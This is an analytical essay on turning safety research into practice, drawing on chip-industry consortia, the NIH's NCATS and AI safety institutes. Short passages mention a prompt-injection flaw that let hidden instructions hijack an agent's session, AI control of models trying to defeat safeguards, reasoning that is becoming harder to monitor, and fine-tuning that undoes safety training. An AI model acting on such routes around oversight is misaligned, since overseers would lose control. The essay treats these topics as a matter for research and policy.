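American chip companies founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982 to pool money for university research. Members help choose the topics, and their engineers advise the students who do much of the work. Many of those students later take jobs in the industry. Getting to know them over several years gives companies a reason to pay for the research, even though rivals can read the published results for free.

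The research consortium SEMATECH was founded in 1987 in response to Japanese competitors' rapid gains in the world chip market. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how it worked. Fourteen American companies joined, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense paid just under half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and members could still do any other research on their own.

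About 220 of the 400 technical staff at Sematech, the US semiconductor research consortium in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told government auditors that the loans were useful because technology spread most easily through personal contact.

SEMATECH first focused on chip-making techniques. It bought machines, experimented with them and passed on what it learned, aiming to cut the width of circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Around 1990 it began to spend much more on helping American equipment makers build better machines. These projects took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, describes many of the equipment makers as too small and short of cash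 to compete consistently. Better machines also helped every SEMATECH member without requiring any of them to reveal how it made its chips.

Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left SEMATECH in 1992 and 1993. They complained that it had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead.

From 1992 the industry also drew up a shared technology roadmap, which SEMATECH helped to coordinate. It listed what each new generation of chips would require, by what year, and which problems nobody yet knew how to solve. A company that made lenses for chip-making machines could then invest in a better lens with some confidence that the makers of other parts were working towards the same date.

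### The dispute over SEMATECH's results

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that membership lowered a company's research spending by about 1.4 per cent of its sales, even after counting the membership fee. The total reduction was about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. They concluded that members had mainly stopped duplicating each other's work. If so, members got equally good research for less money, but they had a strong incentive to make that saving without a public subsidy.

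The data covered only six of the fourteen members because they excluded companies, such as IBM, whose main business was not chips. Members had also chosen to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways the statistics did not capture.

Flamm and Wang object that sharing research can also lead companies to do more of it. Suppose two companies need the same $30 million of preliminary research, after which each can spend $20 million developing its own product and earn $45 million from it. Neither will start alone, because it would spend $50 million to earn $45 million. If they split the preliminary research, each spends only $35 million, and both products become worth developing. Cheaper research may also attract new companies, which then do research of their own. Lower spending by existing members therefore doesn't show why they joined or whether the subsidy was justified.

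It is even harder to tell whether SEMATECH saved the American semiconductor industry. Profits began to recover in 1988, soon after SEMATECH opened, but Irwin and Klenow give three other possible reasons: the dollar had fallen sharply, a trade agreement with Japan had limited foreign competition, and microprocessors had become more important relative to memory chips. SEMATECH's effect on its members' productivity was too uncertain to measure.

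The members' behaviour is better evidence that they found SEMATECH useful. When federal funding ended in 1996, they increased their contributions, which suggests that the consortium was worth having, but also that by then it did not need the subsidy. Intel believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year.

SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies. *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, reports that Intel, Samsung and TSMC had all left by 2015 and that SEMATECH lost its independence that May. Its members had become free to leave, a concern that the early free-riding argument would raise, but the industry had also consolidated into fewer, larger companies that could afford more research of their own.

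### What happened when the government withdrew

Congress tried to revive shared chip research with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $11 billion for it. The Department of Commerce gave the largest award, $7.4 billion, to a new non-profit called Natcast. About 200 companies and universities registered as members, and Natcast planned three research facilities. A former official told AIP, which reports on science policy, that the facilities would fill the gap between small experiments in university laboratories and research on a company's production line.

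In August 2025, under a new administration, the Department of Commerce (2025) told Natcast that its agreement was void because officials had set up the organisation illegally. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) notes that Justice Department lawyers had judged the arrangement lawful. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September. In December, Commerce also ended a $285 million award to SRC for an institute that would build computer models of chip factories, and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

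In all, the department cancelled $7.8 billion of awards. It now plans to run the national centre itself, but by May 2026 it had not approached the defence and energy departments or the National Science Foundation, all of which the law requires it to involve. Meanwhile, it has awarded $900 million to three companies in exchange for shares in them. GAO estimates that the department lost at least two years of planning by changing its approach.

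SEMATECH also lost its federal money, but only after about nine years, by agreement, and when its members were already paying half the budget. An AI safety consortium that wanted government help would be more secure if its members' fees alone could fund the essential work.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that its members fund and govern. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

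The Forum publishes short briefs and technical reports on subjects such as biological risks, computer security and companies' safety frameworks. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, which began with a little over $10 million from companies and philanthropists and makes grants to outside researchers. That is much less than SEMATECH's $200 million a year, and the Forum has no large laboratory where members' staff work together.

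In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most capable models. *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three categories: flaws such as ways around a model's safeguards, outside threats to the models, and abilities that could seriously harm the public. The agreement helps companies fix flaws they have in common, but it does not commit them to fund research or adopt a method.

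The Forum's members have found it easiest to cooperate against a common opponent. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who trained models on the outputs of American models. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that competition law had made members cautious about discussing how to identify such copying and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

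In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found several OpenAI models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer factual questions more often than its own, and so gave fewer false answers. A rival makes a good tester in some ways, because it has the necessary expertise and little reason to overlook faults. But companies that expect to test each other again may test less strictly.

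The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the exercise covered only models that were already public. Testing before release would be more useful, since the developer could still fix what its rival found, but it would also show the rival what the developer was about to sell.

### Four conditions that helped the chip makers

| Condition | Chip makers around 1990 | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
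|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | Bought machines from the same equipment makers | Share some chip and cloud suppliers and outside testers, but write much of their own training software |
| Common standards | Drew up a roadmap with dates and technical targets | Have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe |
| Common outside threat | Feared Japanese competitors | Fear model copying and attacks by criminals |
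| Legal protection | Could register joint research under a 1984 law | Can use the same law, but it is a poor fit for quick, informal contact |

The outside threat is a weaker motive for AI safety research than it looks. Japanese competition gave chip makers a reason to improve manufacturing, which was what SEMATECH studied. Model copying gives AI companies a reason to study copying, but hardly any reason to study whether their own models deceive people. Fear of an accident might be a stronger motive, because a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation for all of them, which would give each company an interest in its rivals' safety.

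A consortium of AI companies could fund outside testing groups the way SEMATECH funded equipment makers. The groups would build and maintain tests that all members use, and no member would have to show its training methods to another. But a group such as METR, which refuses payment from developers for its evaluations, might not accept pooled company money either unless independent people decided how to spend it.

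### Where competition law gets in the way

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 helped make SEMATECH possible. The act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and companies that register a project face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Just Security argues that this suits formal projects better than AI security, where an engineer may need to warn a competitor about a new attack the same day. Getting an opinion from the authorities can take months.

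The authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Under those guidelines, the authorities presumed many collaborations lawful if the participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Forum's six members almost certainly hold more than that, so restoring the old rule would not help them much.

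A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would protect companies that share information or help each other in good faith to deal with listed dangers, such as AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would also cover agreements to delay a release, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors acknowledge in Just Security that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Changing the law may therefore achieve less than its supporters hope.

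Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI, but many wanted clearer official guidance. Such agreements carry far more legal risk than joint research. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally making one (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, has also questioned whether the companies are sincere in asking for both safety rules and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

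A consortium could avoid much of this trouble by developing tests and leaving each company to decide what to release and when.

### Safety research that rivals could share

A company deciding whether to share a piece of research can ask whether it would lose customers if a rival had the result, and whether it would be harmed if the rival lacked it. Tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons are a good candidate for sharing. Few customers choose a chatbot for its score on such a test, and an attack that used any company's model would damage the whole industry. Methods for measuring deception in models, collections of known attacks on them, and a common format for reporting accidents are probably good candidates too.

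Companies would have found learning from human feedback much harder to share, because it made models more useful as well as safer. A filter that raises very few false alarms may also win customers. Research on a model's internal workings can reveal how the developer built it, so companies may prefer to share the tools and keep the results from their best models private.

Some duplication is worth keeping. SEMATECH's members could save money by testing a machine once instead of fourteen times, but two independent teams that study the same safety method can catch each other's mistakes. SEMATECH apparently led chip makers to cut their own research. If a consortium led AI companies to cut their own safety research, they might all come to rely on one flawed test, and they might spend the savings on making models more capable. A consortium could require members to maintain their own safety spending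 and set aside part of its budget for repeating important results.

### Who sets the agenda, and who is left out

Consortia tend to serve the companies that pay for them. SEMATECH's fees weighed most on small companies. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 per cent of its sales, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3 per cent. Small companies said that they could not spare the money or their best engineers, and would probably have had little influence as members. SEMATECH also turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary. At first, it made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with its help, but it dropped this rule in 1991 after strong criticism.

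Keeping results from non-members discourages free-riding, but it makes little sense for a safety test. The public gains when a careless company uses the test, even if the company hasn't paid for it.

Outside researchers can apply to the AI Safety Fund, but a grant gives them no vote on what the Forum's members study. SEMATECH is a partial precedent for giving outsiders a vote, since the equipment makers' association had a seat on its board. An AI consortium could give board seats to university researchers and to developers who build on other companies' models. They could then propose work that the large companies would prefer to avoid.

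The danger of exclusion grows if a consortium also sets standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set rules for testing models and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors, all without government oversight. Its founders could choose tests that their own models already pass, or procedures too expensive for a start-up to follow. A Chamber of Commerce expert warned that industry groups have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

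Joint research can also hold safety back. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting this. To make this kind of delay harder, an AI consortium could publish its tests and the reasons for each pass mark, and its contract could let any member adopt stricter safeguards, or adopt safeguards sooner, without asking the others.

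## Building institutions dedicated to translation

A consortium studies what its members will pay for, so it neglects work that no company expects to gain from. Governments can fund some of that work by setting up an institution whose main job is translation. The best-known example is the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), with a budget of more than $900 million a year. It has contributed to new treatments and survived a proposal to merge it into another institute, but nobody has established how much more research reaches patients because of it.

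### One gene therapy, from trial to approval

NCATS opened in 2011 as part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Most of NIH's other institutes focus on a disease, a part of the body or a group of patients. NCATS works on problems that delay treatments for many diseases, such as slow ethics reviews and laboratory tests that poorly predict side effects.

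NCATS's own laboratories also do work that university scientists are seldom equipped for and that companies may not pay for when a disease has few patients. Before a new drug can enter human trials, regulators want evidence that it is reasonably safe and can be manufactured to a consistent standard. NCATS's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* estimates that there are more than 10,000 rare diseases and that 95 per cent have no approved treatment.

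One of them is AADC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the brain makes too little dopamine and serotonin. The worst affected children typically never learn to hold up their heads or sit. In 2010, doctors in Taiwan began trials of a therapy that puts a working copy of the faulty gene directly into the brain, according to AADC News' *The long road between a promising idea and a child*. NCATS did not yet exist, so it had no part in the idea or the first tests. Its scientists later produced data on the therapy's safety, where it spreads in the body and how to manufacture it. A small company, Agilis Biotherapeutics, needed these data for its application to the US drug regulator.

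European regulators approved the therapy in 2022, and American regulators approved it in 2024 under the name Kebilidi. The American approval was based on a trial of 13 children with no control group. Xtalks reports that eight of the 12 children assessed after 48 weeks had reached milestones such as head control or sitting. Regulators still require another study to confirm the benefit.

NCATS counts Kebilidi as the third drug approval that its laboratories made possible. The laboratories have also helped 56 potential treatments get permission to start human trials, though that permission doesn't show that a treatment works. We don't know whether Agilis would have paid another laboratory to produce the same data.

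NCATS's contribution is easier to see when it takes on a therapy that a company has abandoned. A biotechnology company was developing a gene therapy for methylmalonic acidemia, a life-threatening disorder in which the body can't break down some fats and proteins. The company stopped for reasons unrelated to how promising the therapy was, and donated it to NIH. NCATS and several other institutes are now working to finish developing the therapy and test it in patients, who would otherwise have had no chance of getting it.

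### Sixty hubs for medical research

About two-thirds of NCATS's money goes to Clinical and Translational Science Awards, which began in 2006 and support hubs at more than 60 medical research institutions. A hub supplies services that a single research team could not afford on its own, including statistical help, regulatory advice, training, small grants for pilot studies and staff who work with local patients.

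The hubs also tackle some problems together. In the past, a trial at twenty hospitals might need approval from twenty ethics committees. Under a scheme called SMART IRB, hospitals sign a standard agreement that lets them rely on one committee's review. NCATS reports that approval used to take six to nine months and now takes less than three for 90 per cent of studies.

The agreement probably doesn't deserve all the credit. *Metrics Producing Science*, a history by Molldrem, Moses and colleagues of how evaluators have judged the awards, points out that an NIH policy of using a single ethics review for such trials took effect in 2018, the year the scheme launched. The policy gave hospitals a reason to change, and the agreement saved them from negotiating terms with every partner. More than 1,300 institutions had signed it by 2025.

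### The money and the politics

For 2026, the administration proposed folding NCATS into the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which mainly funds basic research. Congress kept NCATS separate and slightly increased its funding. The figures below come from NCATS's *Budget*, its 2027 budget request and *CCTS Newsletter Copy* (Christiansen and Flaherty, 2026), a bulletin by two Washington representatives.

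| Fiscal year and stage | NCATS in total | For the hub awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, final | $928.3 million | $629.6 million |
| 2026, approved by Congress | $942.3 million | At least $629.6 million |
| 2027, requested by the administration | $873.3 million | $583.5 million |
| 2027, House committee's bill | $954.3 million | $629.6 million |

Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by early December 2026. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If past years are a guide, NCATS will get more than the administration requested. For 2018, for example, the administration requested $557 million and Congress provided $742 million. The hubs probably help, because many members of Congress have one near their voters.

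Individual hubs can lose money even when total funding is secure. The Clinical Research Forum, which campaigns for this kind of research, surveyed the 60 hubs in August 2025 and received 41 replies. Twenty-six hubs reported cuts to their main award, ranging from $40,000 to $1.3 million a year, after the administration removed activities related to diversity and health equity from existing grants. Some awards arrived up to four months late, and one institution had to put staff on reduced hours or unpaid leave. Affected hubs may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the 19 that didn't reply had cuts, more than two-fifths of all hubs did.

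### Grants and papers as evidence

Hubs have usually defended their budgets by counting the grants and publications of the researchers they help. At the University of Michigan, for example, scientists submitted more than 63,000 funding proposals between 2002 and 2012. Overall, 47 per cent succeeded, compared with 75 per cent of those the university's hub had handled. After adjustment for proposal type, year and department, the hub's involvement was still associated with a success rate 23.5 percentage points higher.

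The obvious weakness is self-selection. Scientists who ask a hub for help may be better organised, more experienced or working on stronger ideas than those who don't, and the adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Winning a grant also doesn't mean that the research will reach anyone who could use it.

*The rocky road to translational science* (Hak, Lee and Woo, 2023) compared institutions instead of individual proposals. It examined whether, among 115 leading American research universities, those that received an award went on to do more translational science, defined as basic science with translational features. Based on two complementary measures of their publications, receiving an award did not obviously cause a university to produce more.

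They also found that individual scientists who received direct support from the programme were already producing more translational science than their colleagues, and that their research did not change significantly after they received it. This is what one would expect if hubs mostly attract people who already do this work, and it makes self-selection a more plausible explanation for Michigan's figures.

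But counting basic science papers captures only part of what hubs are for. A hub could halve the time a trial takes, or get a proven treatment into local clinics, without changing the kind of papers its scientists write. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the awards changed what universities research, but provides little evidence about whether they sped up the later steps.

### How the definition of success changed

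The programme has existed for twenty years, long enough for some of its early research to reach patients. Evaluators still can't say how much difference it has made to health, partly because NCATS and its predecessor kept changing what hubs had to measure. Molldrem and colleagues divide this history into five periods:

1. From 2005 to 2011, hubs chose their own measures, while the consulting firm Westat carried out a national evaluation. Westat asked whether hubs had increased their institutions' capacity for research, not whether anyone's health had improved.
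2. From 2010 to 2012, critics attacked NIH's plan to close the centre that ran the awards and move them to NCATS. An advisory board approved the new centre by 12 votes to 1, and the dissenter, Jeremy Berg, later resigned from NIH. Congress then ordered an independent review of the awards.
3. From 2012 to 2014, that review recommended that all hubs use a common set of measures, and NCATS agreed.
4. From 2015, NCATS introduced three measures: how long ethics reviews took, how many publications came from pilot grants, and how many people stayed in translational careers. Each hub had to appoint staff to five roles to put them into practice.
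5. In 2022, NCATS dropped the common measures and left hubs to design their own again. It called the scheme a success because it had taught hubs to use data.

All three common measures tracked research activity. Their advantage was that a hub could influence them within a year or two, but it could have scored well on all three without helping any patients. When NCATS dropped them, it also gave up the only standard figures for comparing hubs.

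Molldrem and colleagues argue that evaluation helped to create translational science as well as measure it, by giving the field shared habits and a story to tell Congress. They work at a university with a hub, and mention that their paper will count towards the hub's targets. Their argument explains how the people running a programme can put great effort into evaluating it and still not know its main result, but it doesn't show that the awards failed.

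### Thirty kinds of benefit

In 2021 NCATS told hubs more firmly that they had to demonstrate effects on health. Many hubs turned to the Translational Science Benefits Model, a checklist that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had published in 2018. It lists 30 kinds of benefit in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Clinical and medical | A new diagnostic procedure or medical device |
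| Community and public health | Health education material, easier access to care |
| Economic | A patent, more cost-effective treatment |
| Policy and legislative | An official report, a change in policy |

The model defines each benefit and suggests where to look for evidence of it. Welch, Daudelin and colleagues (2025) describe how the hub at Tufts University uses the model in *Assessing impact on health, health care, and public support*. They found 30 categories too many to ask busy researchers about, so they regrouped them into two: tools and products, and activities that put those into use. This distinction is valuable because a device that nobody uses counts only in the first group.

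The checklist doesn't solve the problem of attribution. The hub has to ask researchers what became of their projects, often many years later, when some have moved away or forgotten that the hub helped. Welch and colleagues wrote detailed case studies, which they acknowledge show depth more than breadth. A collection of successes also doesn't show how many projects failed, or how many would have succeeded without help. One invention can also appear four times in a count of benefits if it produces a device, a patent, a leaflet and an official recommendation.

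Supporters are more enthusiastic. In *Impact evaluation using the translational science benefits model framework*, Davidson, Hunt and colleagues (2025) introduce eleven articles about the model and call it instrumental in measuring the programme's effects. Douglas Luke, who co-wrote the paper, helped create the model. The paper also reports that hubs "are beginning to systematically measure" their impact, nearly two decades after the first awards.

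A simpler change at Tufts, in how the hub's teams plan their work, may be more useful. The teams used to start by listing their resources and activities, then work towards results. They set targets for how many people would use their services and rarely got as far as discussing health. Now they start with the health improvement they want, ask what would have to change to achieve it, and then choose activities.

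### What such an institution could supply to AI safety

The most useful thing NCATS offers is continuity. A doctoral student leaves and a grant ends, but an institution can keep equipment running and employ people who have done the same difficult step many times. An AI safety equivalent could supply four things:

- **Shared equipment.** It could maintain computing power, current models with public weights and software for running tests, so that each university team need not assemble them again.
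- **Knowledge of what adopters require.** NCATS staff know what evidence a drug regulator wants. An AI institution would need people who know what a developer's engineers check before they add a safeguard, and how to turn a method into a standard that a regulator or customer can demand.
- **Replication.** Its staff could retest promising methods on new models and publish the failures.
- **Careers based on delivery.** It could promote an engineer for making someone else's method reliable, even if the work never led to a paper.

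An institution dedicated to translation could also take over methods that companies abandon for commercial reasons, as NCATS did with the donated gene therapy. A developer that stopped work on a sound safeguard because customers would not pay for it could hand over the code and test results.

### Government institutes and non-profits

Several organisations already do part of this work. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the standards agency NIST. METR is the best-known independent non-profit doing such work. The table compares their positions.

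| Organisation | Access to models | Engineering capacity |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary; has included unreleased models and versions with safeguards removed | Large for the field: more than 100 technical staff, and free testing software called Inspect |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 | Small at first: up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, but with NIST's experience of writing standards |
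| METR | Voluntary, and negotiated with each developer | A few dozen staff, who specialise in measuring what AI agents can do |

The British institute and CAISI have each had a documented influence on OpenAI's products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI then changed how it configured its products and retrained some of its filters. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

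In these two cases, government testers found faults and OpenAI fixed them. That is valuable, but closer to audit and feedback than to translation, because the testers did not bring a neglected research method into use. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had no obligation to publish any advice it ignored.

METR's case is closer to translation. When it was still called ARC Evals, it developed the idea that a company should say in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and test its models for those abilities as they improve. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. Other leading developers soon followed, perhaps because companies could adopt such a policy without changing their software and could choose their own thresholds. It is harder to establish how much these policies have changed what companies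 do.

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The fund offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, computing power and advice from the institute's staff. This could help a university team test its method at a realistic scale. But the fund supports research, including mathematical theory, so someone still has to get successful methods into products. The institute's chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and its staff have continued to work on that method, which still has no confirmed use.

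Developers give the British institute, CAISI and METR access voluntarily and can withdraw it. NCATS rarely has this problem, because a company that wants to sell a drug must satisfy the regulator and often welcomes help. The British institute has the strongest engineering team of the three and seems best placed to take on translation. CAISI would be better suited to turning a proven method into a standard. METR can criticise companies and governments more freely, but it would need far more staff to maintain other people's software.

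### Choosing the measures before the work begins

An AI institution could avoid NCATS's difficulty by publishing its measures before it spends any money, and keeping them for the whole funding period. It should start with the result it wants, as the Tufts hub now does. For a safeguard, that might be fewer successful attacks on the chatbots of companies that have no safety staff. Suitable measures would be:

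1. **What happened to every method.** The institution would list each method it accepted and report on all of them after five years, including those it dropped.
2. **Replication.** It would count how many methods it had retested and published results for within a year. A clear failure would count as much as a success, so that staff had no reason to hide one.
3. **Use.** It would name the developers running each method in deployed systems two years after the work ended, and the share of requests covered. Someone outside both organisations would confirm this.
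4. **Effect.** Independent testers would measure successful attacks and false alarms before and after adoption, using attacks that the developer had not seen.

These figures would still not show what would have happened without the institution. If it had more good methods than it could take on, it could choose among them by lottery and track the rest for comparison. Suppose 20 methods qualify and it picks ten. Three years later, developers are using four of those ten and two of the others.

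The institution's methods did twice as well, but chance could easily explain that. Even if its help made no difference and developers would have adopted the same six methods anyway, the lottery would put at least four of the six in the institution's group 31 per cent of the time. The institution would have to combine the results of several rounds before claiming credit. Applicants who lose the lottery may also refuse to report what became of their work, so the institution should make follow-up a condition of entry and pay them for their time.

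## Where the comparisons with AI safety fail

Most of the remedies described so far come from fields with many independent users, records that outsiders can examine and results that anyone can count. AI safety mostly lacks these, so some remedies will work worse than they did elsewhere, though a few should work better.

### A handful of companies make the decisions

Thousands of hospitals decided separately whether to give steroids before premature births. If five frontier developers each served a fifth of all users, persuading one company to adopt a safety measure would protect a fifth of users. Working directly with one company's engineers therefore matters more for frontier developers than it did for hospitals, and mailed guidelines and campaigns aimed at opinion leaders matter less. The AI Security Institute already works this way, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute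 Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

A government can also deal with all the main AI companies together. In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It would be hard to get most of a country's hospitals to agree to a similar commitment in three months.

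It is difficult to run experiments on frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. Researchers could test audit and feedback in hundreds of trials because there were plenty of clinics to assign at random. Suppose they picked three of six AI companies at random and helped them adopt a method, and only those three adopted it. Even if the help made no difference and the same three would have adopted the method anyway, this result would occur 5 per cent of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Evidence on how to persuade frontier developers will therefore come mainly from case histories.

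These companies are also only part of the industry. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes Chinese developers as often making no attempt at safety and releasing their models' weights as soon as post-training ends. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists. Medicine's ways of reaching a large, scattered profession are still useful for reaching the many downstream developers.

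### The inventors often work for the adopters

In medicine, someone usually has to take a finding from a university to a hospital, whereas the inventor of an AI safety method often works for the same company as the engineers who could use it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The universities produced about twice as many of these as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for such work than any of the universities.

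A company does not need a licence to use a method its own staff invented, or a guideline to learn that the method exists. Technology transfer and literature reviews are therefore less useful for in-house research. How the company works matters more, including whether its safety researchers have any say over its products. Safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large developers, according to Arb Research's estimates from public information.

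In-house research also leaves some subjects out. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. To measure research on the risks of models in use, they searched titles and abstracts for words connected with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' matched. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them, and only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. They also found little or no published research on how many downstream developers install safeguards, or how well they do it.

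Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their figures only partly support the commercial explanation, because universities, which don't sell chatbots, did hardly better. Their count may also understate how much companies study these risks. It relied on a keyword search, which misses papers that use other words, and it left out system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models. Arb Research notes that much of the safety work OpenAI makes public now appears in its system cards.

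If companies neglect a subject, they are unlikely to have built their own version of a method for it. Grants for prototypes and agreements to hand over the results are then more useful than for alignment training, on which the companies already spend heavily.

### Outsiders cannot see the gap

Schmidtke and colleagues could use two decades of hospital records to check whether English surgeons had acted on a trial. AI companies publish nothing comparable. An outsider can send a chatbot dangerous requests and see whether it refuses them, but can't tell from the replies whether the developer filtered the pre-training data or used debate in training. Outsiders therefore often can't confirm that a method is unused, or check a company's claim to have adopted it.

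Strauss and colleagues write that companies keep detailed logs of what their models do, while independent researchers have to rely on incidents that reach the press and a few collections of released conversations. In a letter to the US Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow best practice or even keep their own commitments.

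Secrecy weakens any remedy that starts by measuring use, including audit and feedback, but it strengthens the case for disclosure rules and for auditors with access to a company's systems. In a proposal by Strauss and colleagues, academics whose identity had been checked would get limited samples of data, accredited auditors would see more under a confidentiality agreement, and regulators could demand the rest. The auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire could at least confirm that a safeguard is running. But the companies will choose and presumably pay them, and may not publish what they find.

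Two of the remedies, stricter liability and data sharing, also conflict. Strauss and colleagues regard companies' secrecy as a rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits, because logs can contain evidence of harm. Stricter liability would give a company more reason to adopt safeguards, but also more reason to hide its failures. Strauss and colleagues therefore want some legal protection for companies that share data. American banks already have similar protection when they report suspicious transactions in good faith.

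### No equivalent of survival

The first steroid trial could show a benefit with only a few hundred women because early death was common among premature babies. Many AI safety methods are meant to prevent very rare failures. If a model completes *n* test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, because even at that rate, about one in 20 such test runs would have no serious failures. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate might be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handled a million tasks a day would have about 300 serious failures daily.

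Running more tests helps only if they resemble real use. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) compares the problem to testing ordinary software, where the number of possible routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions in it. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow more than a billion routes. Testers can try only a small sample, so any conclusion about the rest depends on assumptions about where the errors are.

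Researchers can measure a substitute, such as the share of attacks that succeed. But substitutes can mislead, as heart rhythm did when doctors used it to judge lidocaine.

Some safety research has no outcome to measure yet because it concerns future systems. AI control, for example, studies how people could get useful work out of a model that was actively trying to defeat its safeguards. A company might reasonably leave such a method unused until its models could make such an attempt, so its absence from today's products would not mean that the research had failed or been neglected.

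The number of companies using a method is therefore a poor measure of this kind of research, and funding programmes that require a user within three years are poorly suited to it. However, people can defend any failed method by saying that its time has not come. To prevent this, researchers could state in advance which abilities in a model would make the method necessary. They could also test it on models deliberately trained to misbehave, although success there might not carry over to a model that had learned to misbehave by itself.

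### Methods that expire

Drug trials stay relevant for decades because human bodies change very slowly, but AI models change within months. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading this text for signs of bad intent, but warned that the opportunity might not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

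A safeguard can also stop working when someone retrains the same model. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples undid a model's safety training. Even harmless examples could weaken it, so a downstream developer might accidentally remove protection. Tests go out of date too. Strauss and colleagues point out that test sets are built around the known failures of older models, and that the next model has almost certainly been trained on the questions.

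Waiting for careful testing loses more of a method's benefit in AI than in medicine, because AI methods become obsolete sooner. Suppose a thorough trial takes a year and nobody uses the method until it ends. If new models would make the method obsolete after 18 months, users lose two-thirds of the benefit. If the method is a drug that stays useful for 50 years, they lose 2 per cent.

Short-lived methods strengthen the case for a permanent institution that can keep retesting them, and weaken the case for occasional guidelines and one-off prototype grants.

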